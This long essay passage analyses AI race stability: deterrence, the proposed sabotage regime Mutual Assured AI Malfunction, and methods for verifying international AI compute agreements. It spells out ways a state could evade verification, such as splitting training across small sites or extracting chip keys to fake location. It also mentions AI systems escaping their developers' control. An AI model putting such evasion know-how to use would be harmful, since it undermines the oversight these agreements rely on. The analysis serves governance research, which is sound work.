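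Fearon argues convincingly that a government would find it very hard to know that a disarming strike would work, and most governments would not risk their cities on an untested plan. The argument is less reassuring about timing, because defenders need years to build some of these countermeasures and AI might improve an attacker's targeting faster than that. Fearon also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, but such results often concern the hardest cases of a problem, and an attacker needs only a good enough answer for one particular enemy.

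Some of the countermeasures are dangerous. Fearon mentions missiles that are programmed before launch and need no further contact, which protects them from hackers but means nobody could recall them. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state could therefore restore its ability to retaliate while raising the risk of an accidental war.

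Leaders also act on what they believe. In another chapter of the RAND volume, Karl Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to building it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack. Faulty AI can feed such fears. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who had a language model write an intelligence report. The model's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The error reached people who could order an attack, though it is hard to judge how close this came to war.

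Whether countries can still retaliate with nuclear weapons also affects how much a country would gain by winning the AI race. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If Fearon is right, a country that fell behind in AI could likewise lose markets and influence but keep its independence. The payoff from an unanswered breakout (T) would then be lower, and waiting while a rival advances (S) would be less bad.

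*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a leader that builds AGI and keeps control of it dominates in every domain, so the loser cannot strike back. If the leader fails to control it, both are ruined. Under these assumptions, a threat to retaliate later is empty, and rivals have to act before the project finishes.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for acting early comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which describes a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival's project that looks like a bid for unilateral dominance. If all states know this, they should not think such a bid is worth making.

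Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state building superintelligence would give its rivals reason to stop the project, since they would be in danger along with everyone else if the state lost control of it and at the state's mercy if it kept control. They also believe the rivals could stop it, because the largest data centers are expensive, conspicuous and too hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is remarkably lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

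Rivals threaten to sabotage the AI project, and they can escalate in steps. They might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then openly attack computer systems, and bomb facilities only as a last resort. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and so build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the most plausible path to a decisive lead, and also a plausible way for a state to lose control of what it builds.

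Several measures are supposed to keep the standoff steady:

- Governments explain in advance which steps they would take and why, and keep discussing where the lines are.
- They build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
- They refrain from hardening their AI projects against sabotage, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once limited defenses against nuclear missiles.
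- They let others verify what their data centers are doing, so that nobody attacks one that only runs a consumer chatbot.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He argues that the Cold War standoff held because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force, and say MAIM requires neither retaliation nor knowing who carried out the sabotage.

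This answers the objection that MAIM is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence, but it also shows why MAIM is harder to maintain. Nuclear peace continues if nobody does anything, whereas MAIM requires somebody to notice whenever a rival comes close to a decisive advance, judge the situation correctly and act in time.

### Seeing the trigger

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could track a rival's progress in AI. He argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than its American rivals. Progress may also come too fast for spies to follow, and it may happen in many laboratories at once. Spying creates another problem, since a government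 that watches a rival's research can also steal it.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. Arnold imagines that China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and American officials wrongly conclude that it is racing to superintelligence and order sabotage. American spies might instead miss a new design and learn of it only after China had won the race.

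The higher the stakes, the less evidence a government needs before it attacks. If it believes that domination by a rival would be 20 times as bad as the consequences of sabotage (an invented ratio), it should attack whenever it sees more than a 5% chance that the rival is about to succeed. Of the projects it judged to be at that threshold, 19 out of 20 would be harmless. Each side knows that the other reasons this way, so each may try to attack first.

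Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would endanger any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives governments reasons to talk and to open their data centers to inspection. This is a good reply to anyone who would leave the race unmanaged. But they concede that the problem exists, so their reply does little to show that MAIM could last or that it is safer than an agreement not to race.

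Critics also say the trigger for an attack is too vague. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that no obvious threshold would justify an attack, and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". David Abecassis worries that recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years. They add that deterrence can work without exact red lines. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. If talks fail, minor sabotage early on can show a rival that it has gone too far.

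The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would notice if it failed, whereas the change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them is likely to be gradual. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible, since coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. If AI did 70% of a laboratory's research one year, 80% the next and 90% the year after (invented figures), perhaps no single step would seem worth a war. A rival could therefore cross a vague line in small steps, although the line can still deter a sudden and obvious advance.

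### Gambling on the prize

Even a clear threat may fail to deter a state that expects to gain enough from advanced AI. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well continue its program.

Suppose that success would be worth W more than restraint, and that suffering sabotage would be worth c less. If rivals stop a breakout with probability m, a state gains by trying unless

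m ≥ W/(W + c).

With invented values of 9 for W and 1 for c, rivals would have to stop at least 90% of attempts to deter them. If c were also 9, they would need to stop only half. If a sabotaged attempt left the side that made it no worse off than restraint would have, c would be 0, and only certain failure would deter it.

Rehman and colleagues are probably too pessimistic about c. MAIM does not require a state to give up all AI, so a state that held back could keep its data centers and the income they bring, which it could lose by trying to break out. However, a state that failed might be able to recover and try again, and even a small chance of success adds up over repeated attempts.

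Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Escalating sabotage would slow it down, push it toward less dangerous methods, and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If it pressed on, its rivals would have clear evidence of hostile intentions and could consider stronger steps. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected this response. Their case rests partly on delay, though, which preserves the peace only if governments use the time to reach something better. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify.

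Others doubt that a breakout would bring such a large prize. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. If it couldn't, W would be smaller and a weaker threat would be enough to deter a breakout, but rivals would also have less reason to risk carrying it out.

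### Protected data centers

A state that fears sabotage will want to protect its laboratories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race, but they warn that the situation would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. The only threat left would be a missile strike, so a leader would have to choose between letting a rival win and bombing a nuclear power.

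Mazarr already finds that threat hard to believe, because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking of a few huge data centers, which would be easier targets. Both views could be right, because stopping one training run for a month takes much less force than keeping a whole country from trying again.

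Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting everything would take so much time and money that a state could fall behind in the race. That may be true during a sprint, when every month counts. But over decades, a country could harden its data centers gradually as it replaced them and say, often truthfully, that it was guarding against thieves. As noted earlier, securing a few leading laboratories seems to be one of the most valuable defenses against anyone who might copy a dangerous model. But MAIM works only if foreign governments can sabotage those laboratories, and it is difficult to leave a system open to one skilled intruder without leaving it open to others.

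### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr would rather reduce the fear that leads states to attack. His strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", is based on a different forecast, that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and that discoveries will take years to become products or weapons. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could subdue the rest, and attacking to prevent such a moment would be pointless.

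The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would watch the other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr puts most weight on this last element, resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities so that nobody could expect to get away with a first strike.

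This plan is closer to self-enforcing than MAIM is, because a country gains by making itself resilient whatever its rival does. It also keeps more of what made nuclear deterrence stable, since an attacker would expect its victim to survive and respond. But it depends heavily on the forecast. If a recursion turned a small lead into a decisive one within months, dispersed and well-defended data centers would let a country finish a breakout undisturbed. Mazarr acknowledges that a single, profound threshold would change the situation, and that leaders who believed in such a threshold might act rashly even if none existed.

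Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack on AI projects into protecting the projects, threatening the attacker, and reassuring the rival. A government can combine them, but it cannot protect its projects as fully as possible while also leaving them vulnerable enough to give a rival the most reassurance. He adds that most ways of protecting AI facilities seem unthreatening, because they provide little power to attack. But they would still worry a rival whose only safeguard against defeat is sabotage, since each added protection would make sabotage less effective.

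### Promising not to dominate

A country that is about to win could instead try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival ("trampling"). They believe this would be difficult if a rival were certain that America would gain an overwhelming advantage, but much easier if the rival had doubts.

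Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival considers a war now to be a quarter as bad as being trampled by America later. It should attack only if it puts the risk of being trampled above 25%. It might see a 50% chance that AI can provide enough of an advantage to trample it, a 50% chance that America would get that advantage, and a 40% chance that America would then abuse it. Multiplying these gives a 10% risk, so the rival waits. If it became certain of the first two, the risk would rise to 40%. To prevent an attack, American reassurance would then have to lower the estimated chance of abuse to 25%.

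An ordinary promise not to seek domination may not be enough. In Patell and Guest's model, a public pledge binds an aggressive government only if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won. Other countries usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation.

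Spending money to prove good intentions works no better. An aggressive government would spend it too, because it has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding war until it is ready. A government's preferences can also change. A rival may trust the current president and still fear the next one, or suspect that great power would change anyone.

Patell and Guest therefore explore ways to make abuse costly or impossible:

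| Method | How it would restrain the stronger state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | It keeps many of its AI chips in another country and uses them remotely. The host can seize or destroy them if it attacks. | It may seize the chips back, or gain more from attacking than it loses |
| Active shields | Its weapons can fire only in response to an attack, or cannot work inside a rival's territory. | It may fool the sensors or secretly build other weapons |
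| Automatic degradation | If it strikes first, key systems lock or lose power. | A false alarm could disable an innocent country |

An agreement between several powers could include a similar penalty, with each able to destroy the others' compute if they cheat. Patell and Guest call their three mechanisms speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. The limits would matter most if one country were far ahead, but that country would then have the least need to accept them, so the time to agree would be before anyone knew who would win.

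A simple promise not to dominate others depends on forbearance, because a state that later gained an overwhelming advantage would have to choose not to use it. The promise could become self-enforcing if the state placed assets in escrow that were worth more than it could gain from domination, and forfeited them if it broke the promise. But in a world that AI has made much richer, a penalty that would be ruinous today might be trivial. The escrow would have to grow with the economy, and somebody would have to insist on that every few years.

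### What deterrence depends on, and whom it cannot reach

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on restraint. Each side has to leave its AI projects exposed when it could gain by protecting them, and the gain grows as the projects become more valuable. Each side also has to avoid using its access to the other's projects for ordinary advantage. Spies who can disable a rival's most dangerous training run can probably also steal its models or spoil its commercial products. If they do so often, the rival will shut them out, and they will no longer be able to stop a breakout.

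Nuclear deterrence requires less of this restraint. By hiding its missiles better, a country protects itself and usually makes its enemy's first strike less tempting, so self-interest and stability are aligned. They conflict when a country tries to build a missile shield or find its enemy's launchers. Fearon's argument implies that such attempts will probably fail. If so, nuclear deterrence does not depend on countries choosing not to try.

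Neither kind of threat works on people who expect to lose everything anyway. Mueller recalls that Japan's leaders launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine China's leaders feeling the same desperation if they faced decisive defeat in the race to AGI. A state that is losing might welcome an exchange of attacks that destroyed both sides' data centers, because its rival would lose more. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

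Threats of retaliation also fail to deter attackers who expect to stay hidden. A government would quickly know who had bombed its data centers, but it might never learn who had corrupted a training run or killed a researcher. Better ways to trace attacks would help, and Mueller considers them useful under any strategy.

Bostrom argued that a few people would use a devastating weapon whatever the consequences, and no threat will deter them. A threat against a government also can't restrain an AI system that the government no longer controls. And if training a superintelligence someday required only widely available hardware, rivals would have no conspicuous data center to threaten.

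## Whether cheating would be noticed in time

A threat to punish or sabotage a breakout can work only if somebody notices the breakout. Verification, or checking that other parties keep an agreement, has to detect a violation, give governments enough evidence to judge how much it matters, and leave them time to respond.

Suppose inspectors find 500 undeclared AI chips in a warehouse. A careless supplier may have left them there, or they may be spares for a secret project with 50,000. Until the inspectors know which, their governments cannot tell whether to send an inquiry or an ultimatum. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if the answer comes only after the project has trained its model and copied it elsewhere, it is too late to serve as a warning. If a project needs six months to get from its first forbidden step to a decisive lead, and governments need two months to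 agree on a response and carry it out (both figures invented), inspectors have four months to find the project and work out what it is.

Fast detection also makes an ordinary agreement easier to keep. With the invented payoffs used earlier, a party would keep the agreement only if it gave next year at least half the weight of this year. A government that gives next year only 30% would cheat if rivals took a year to notice. If they noticed and responded within a month, it would keep the agreement, because it gives next month about 90% of the weight of this month.

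### The methods, from least access to most

The readiness ratings below draw mainly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
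| Satellite and energy monitoring | Large data centers, even undeclared ones | Small sites, and what any site computes | In use |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff | Usable now |
| Chip tracking | Chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold before tracking began | Trade data usable now, registries and location checks soon |
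| Data-center inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | Undeclared sites, and most of what chips compute | Usable now, with permission |
| Records of what chips computed | Forbidden training on declared chips | Work on undeclared chips | Pilots only |
| Limits built into hardware | Attempts at forbidden work, which they block | Older chips, and flaws in the design | Mostly years away |

### Satellites and power meters

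Data centers are detectable mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how detectability changes with a data center's size, measured in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip.

| Chips | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on so small a building |
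| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. But deliberate concealment makes sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

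Electricity records have a similar weakness, because a load of 0.1 MW can't be picked out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Even a huge load may not come from AI. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a 700 MW site that had nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centers, notes that images may not show who owns the chips or who uses them.

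Satellite images are more useful for checking declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found mismatches between company announcements and activity on the ground. A government that declared a half-built site idle would risk being caught the same way.

### Whistleblowers

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well, because both methods have a strong record in other fields and can test many kinds of claim. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it (an invented figure). If 500 people know, the chance that somebody reports it within a year is 99%. If 50 know, it is about 40%, and if ten know, about 10%. So a small project is harder to detect through whistleblowers, as it is by satellite. AI that takes over more of the research would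 reduce the number of people who need to know about a project.

A government can also frighten everyone at once, which would lower all of those chances. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think governments could set up such programs quickly, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centers, partly because a cheater could spread one training run across many small sites. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor because one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors.

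Chips that have already been sold are difficult to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder but would leave about a million unaccounted for. If they are right, the largest possible secret cluster would have about a million chips, roughly a hundred times the size of a site that satellites can usually find.

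A chip could also help to prove where it is. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, whatever holds the key is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. But MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips and use it to reply from the right place while the chip runs somewhere else. A government could also claim to have lost a shipment of chips.

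### Inside the data center

Inspectors could start counting chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras at once if governments let them in. But *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates compulsory hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

The number of sites could also overwhelm inspectors. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to visit fairly small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. If a team can inspect 50 a year (an invented rate), visiting each one annually would take 200 to 600 teams.

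Inspectors who visit a data center can see which chips are there, but not what the chips did last month. To check that, they need "compute accounting", in which the operator records every job and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. For example, a hypothetical data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 95% of them were used, 360,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needs 3 million chip-hours would not fit in that remainder, but it would fit if it were spread over nine months, or across nine similar data centers in one month.

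Inspectors can check the records by rerunning randomly chosen jobs on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the recorded jobs are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors could instead try to recognize training from its pattern of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for this method in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

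Engineering work on verification has begun on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which recomputes work done on one rack of chips, far fewer than the tens of thousands a data center can hold. It also describes a test site at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the failures too.

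### Limits built into the hardware

Governments could restrict what chips can do instead of checking what they did. Scher and Thiergart favor limiting bandwidth. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas a model that answers questions needs to send and receive little more than text. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else could serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. However, new training methods weaken this limit because they need less communication. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though those models are small by current standards.

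Chips could also require a regularly renewed license to keep working, as in Buterin's proposal for weekly permits. Ansari cites an estimate that such security features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work started in 2026, enough of them would be in use between about 2031 and 2034.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device that could keep records and enforce limits. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. The processor reads the data going in and out and signs statements about the chip's work. Many devices can combine their statements into one, for example to show that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing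 the exact amount. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret key and can destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that reaching a very high standard of security will take several years.

Would an agreement built on such devices last? Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two powers that value the agreement at 1. Winning a race is worth V, and both losing it and a catastrophe are worth 0. If q is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and x is the chance that whoever defects first wins a race that doesn't, neither side gains by defecting as long as

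V(1 − q)x < 1.

For their example, they assume that V is 1.5 and q is 10%, so the agreement holds if x is below 74%. With V at 2, the limit falls to 56%, so even a modest head start would make cheating tempting. They acknowledge that the model is somewhat too optimistic, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 (an invented value), the 74% limit would drop to 68%.

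Verification matters here because it reduces x. If the devices only verify, a government that catches its rival cheating can drop its own restraint the same day, which keeps x close to 50%. But the agreement could also collapse suddenly, with both sides holding huge numbers of unrestricted chips.

If the devices also enforce shared rules, nobody can leave so quickly. But if a state had secretly found a way around the rules, its rivals would still be bound by them, and x could be very high. That state might even lock down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign the next software update. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the other powers extend the old rules if that happens.

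They conclude that agreements based on verification alone would probably be more stable, unless a violation could become decisive within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025. That exception deserves more weight if you expect AI to improve itself very rapidly.

Either kind of agreement depends on honest factories. If inspectors took apart one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance if there were just one. A cheat would need many altered devices to train a large model in secret, but might need only one to steal a finished model.

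### How soon a full system could work

In a report published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. States could already verify a jointly funded project, for instance. They could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI in drones and other weapons would remain very hard to verify, because the devices move around and armies keep them secret.

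Harack and colleagues reached these conclusions under deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

Their optimism rests largely on equipment outside the AI chip, such as monitors on network cables, which engineers might design and install within months. Adding features inside the chip would take years, and a rival could not be sure that the features had no hidden purpose.

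Scher and Thiergart sound more pessimistic. They consider cheats with the resources of a major state, and say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research before they can be used. But they also argue that access can often replace technology. If a government lets inspectors walk through its data centers, for example, there is less need for chips that report their own location. They therefore think many agreements could be verified even at short notice, provided leaders want it badly enough.

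Both reports are more convincing about declared chips than about hidden ones. Harack and colleagues assume that training works well across many small sites. If so, even perfect checks of the known data centers are not enough, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as sites shrink. The case for a lasting halt therefore depends on a nearly complete count of the world's AI chips, preferably made before anyone has a reason to hide them.

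Better algorithms could also let a cheater manage with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways to verify limits on AI research itself, but warns that such work could serve as a guide for evaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that the cost of monitoring must also not exceed what either country gains from cooperating.

### When three methods fail together

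No single method is good enough, so most proposals combine several. Suppose three methods each catch an ongoing violation in 30% of years (an invented rate). If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it in a given year is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so together they catch it in about 66% of years.

But detection methods often fail for the same reason. A cheat who moves from one large site to twenty small ones becomes harder to find by satellite, from the air and through power records. In the table, some violations are invisible to all three methods, and the others are easier to catch, so that each method's detection rate stays at 30%. The last column uses the earlier rule that a penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection.

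| Violations invisible to all three | Chance that each method catches one of the others | Caught within a year | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 66% | 3.0 |
| 25% | 40% | 59% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 60% | 47% | 4.3 |
| 70% | 100% | 30% | 6.7 |

In the bottom row, the three methods together are no better than one. A treaty office that looked only at each method's record would see 30% in every row and might never notice that the rows differ.

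More time does not solve this problem. Over five years, the independent methods would catch 99.5% of violations. But if half of all violations are permanently invisible, monitoring would catch at most half, even over fifty years.

A fourth method helps much more if it fails for different reasons than the others. In the 50% row, adding a method that catches 30% would raise the yearly rate from 47% to only 49% if it has the same blind spot, but to 63% if it is independent. This favors mixing kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers that include equipment on the chip, equipment off the chip and people. Krawec describes a similar approach in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency compares a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and with outside information such as news reports and trade data.

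Even the 66% is less reassuring when there is little time to respond. If the chance of catching a still-undetected violation is the same each month, methods that catch 66% of violations within a year catch only about 23% within three months.

### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, though this was not their only disagreement, and the treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

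Suppose, using invented figures, that there had been 100 unexplained tremors a year and ten were secret tests. Three random inspections would have had a 27% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have had a 53% chance. Scientists can calculate those percentages but cannot determine scientifically whether 27% is enough. Daley argues that both governments' numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept.

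Opponents of an agreement can exploit that doubt. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This would have been difficult, but critics of the test ban treated the possibility as proof that verification could not work. Daley expects the same argument about AI, since somebody will always be able to describe a way to hide a training run. He recommends that governments test detection and evasion methods together before their positions harden. Scientists did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took them two decades.

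How much doubt is tolerable depends on how much harm a missed violation could do. Harack and colleagues note that states accepted a ban on biological weapons with no verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Few governments would think the same of a secret superintelligence. An indefinite halt therefore requires very reliable detection of large projects. A managed agreement can survive more missed violations, because the violator's rivals are still advancing.

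### When inspection helps an attacker

Governments might accept more inspection if it revealed only cheating. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspection can seldom be limited in this way. Enough access to assure a rival may also show the rival where to attack. Daley explains that a monitor checking the size of one training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilize compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. This would give the monitor's government a list of targets if the agreement later collapsed.

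Cheating is hardest to detect when forbidden and permitted work can happen in the same building. Analysts can count missile silos from orbit, but someone has to go inside to find out whether a fermenter holds beer, vaccine or a biological weapon. AI data centers are as easy to spot as silos, but analysts can't tell from outside whether the work in them is permitted.

Harack and colleagues offer a technical reply:

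1. While a data center works, its equipment computes a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from each piece of data and software. The code reveals nothing about the original, but nobody can later swap in a different original without a mismatch.
2. The operator gives the rival only the codes.
3. The operator later loads the originals into a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there check the originals against the codes, run tests that both sides accept, and release only the results.

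The codes could come from "confidential computing" features in existing AI chips or from new network equipment. With both, a single flaw could not defeat the whole system. For military sites, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centers in shipping containers, which would carry monitors but move to undisclosed places.

None of this is ready for a large training run. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the confidential features did not yet work across many AI chips at once, and Scher and Thiergart call trusted shared infrastructure "a tall order". Daley adds that even narrow reports leak information. Their timing may reveal how often a laboratory trains new models, and gaps in them may reveal how often its chips fail. A rival can also store the reports and analyze them later with better AI. The codes hide a computation's contents much better than its time and place, and an attacker choosing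 targets may care more about time and place.

Daley fears a spiral. A government worried about spying allows less access, which leaves more doubt, and critics in the other country then demand more access than before. Privacy-preserving methods could slow it. Governments could also keep AI data centers away from secret military equipment, which needs no new technology and would make them less afraid of inspections.

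### After a violation comes to light

Detecting a violation does not make it worth punishing. Suppose a government catches a rival cheating. Sanctions would set the rival back 10 points and the government 4, while ignoring the breach would set the government back 3 (invented figures). The government is better off ignoring it, and if the rival knows this, even perfect detection will not deter it from cheating.

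The obvious punishment for cheating is to resume the race, which Aarne and Petrie assume a betrayed party would do. That makes sense only if racing (R) is better for that party than waiting while the rival advances (S). Fear of losing control of AI makes restraint attractive, but it can also lead a government to think racing is worse than waiting. Its threat to race is then hard to believe and less likely to deter cheating.

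Daley suggests agreeing in advance on smaller penalties, such as stricter inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. A government is more likely to carry these out because they would harm it less than a race would. But they will not stop a country from cheating if it expects to gain a permanent advantage before the penalties hurt it. Such a country also has little reason to accept monitoring, since early warning would mainly help its rivals.

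## Whether restraint gets harder to keep as technology advances

Inspectors who can check an agreement this year may be unable to check it in ten years, because the forbidden step may by then take fewer chips, less money and fewer people. Judging an end state that depends on an agreement therefore requires asking whether breaking the agreement takes fewer resources each year.

Restraint on AI probably does get harder to keep, because factories keep adding chips, researchers keep finding ways to do more with each chip, and models that once needed a data center soon run on ordinary machines. Using past data, Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling about every ten months. In 2024, it estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. In August 2025, it found that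 a single gaming chip could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier, though training a new model takes far more compute than running a finished one. These rates may have changed since, and an agreement could slow them.

### How a secret project shrinks

Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips when governments sign an agreement, and better algorithms and chips then halve that number every year. The table shows when the run would reach the sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten found increasingly hard to recognize from outside. The starting size and both rates are invented.

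| Chips the run needs | What the site resembles | Years until then, if the need halves every year | Years until then, if it halves every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A data center with large cooling equipment | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | A hospital, hotel or supermarket | 6.6 | 20 |
| 100 | An ordinary commercial building | 10 | 30 |

If research progress slows to a third of its speed, inspectors can enforce a halt for three times as long. A halt that relies only on counting chips would therefore fail much sooner than one that also slows research.

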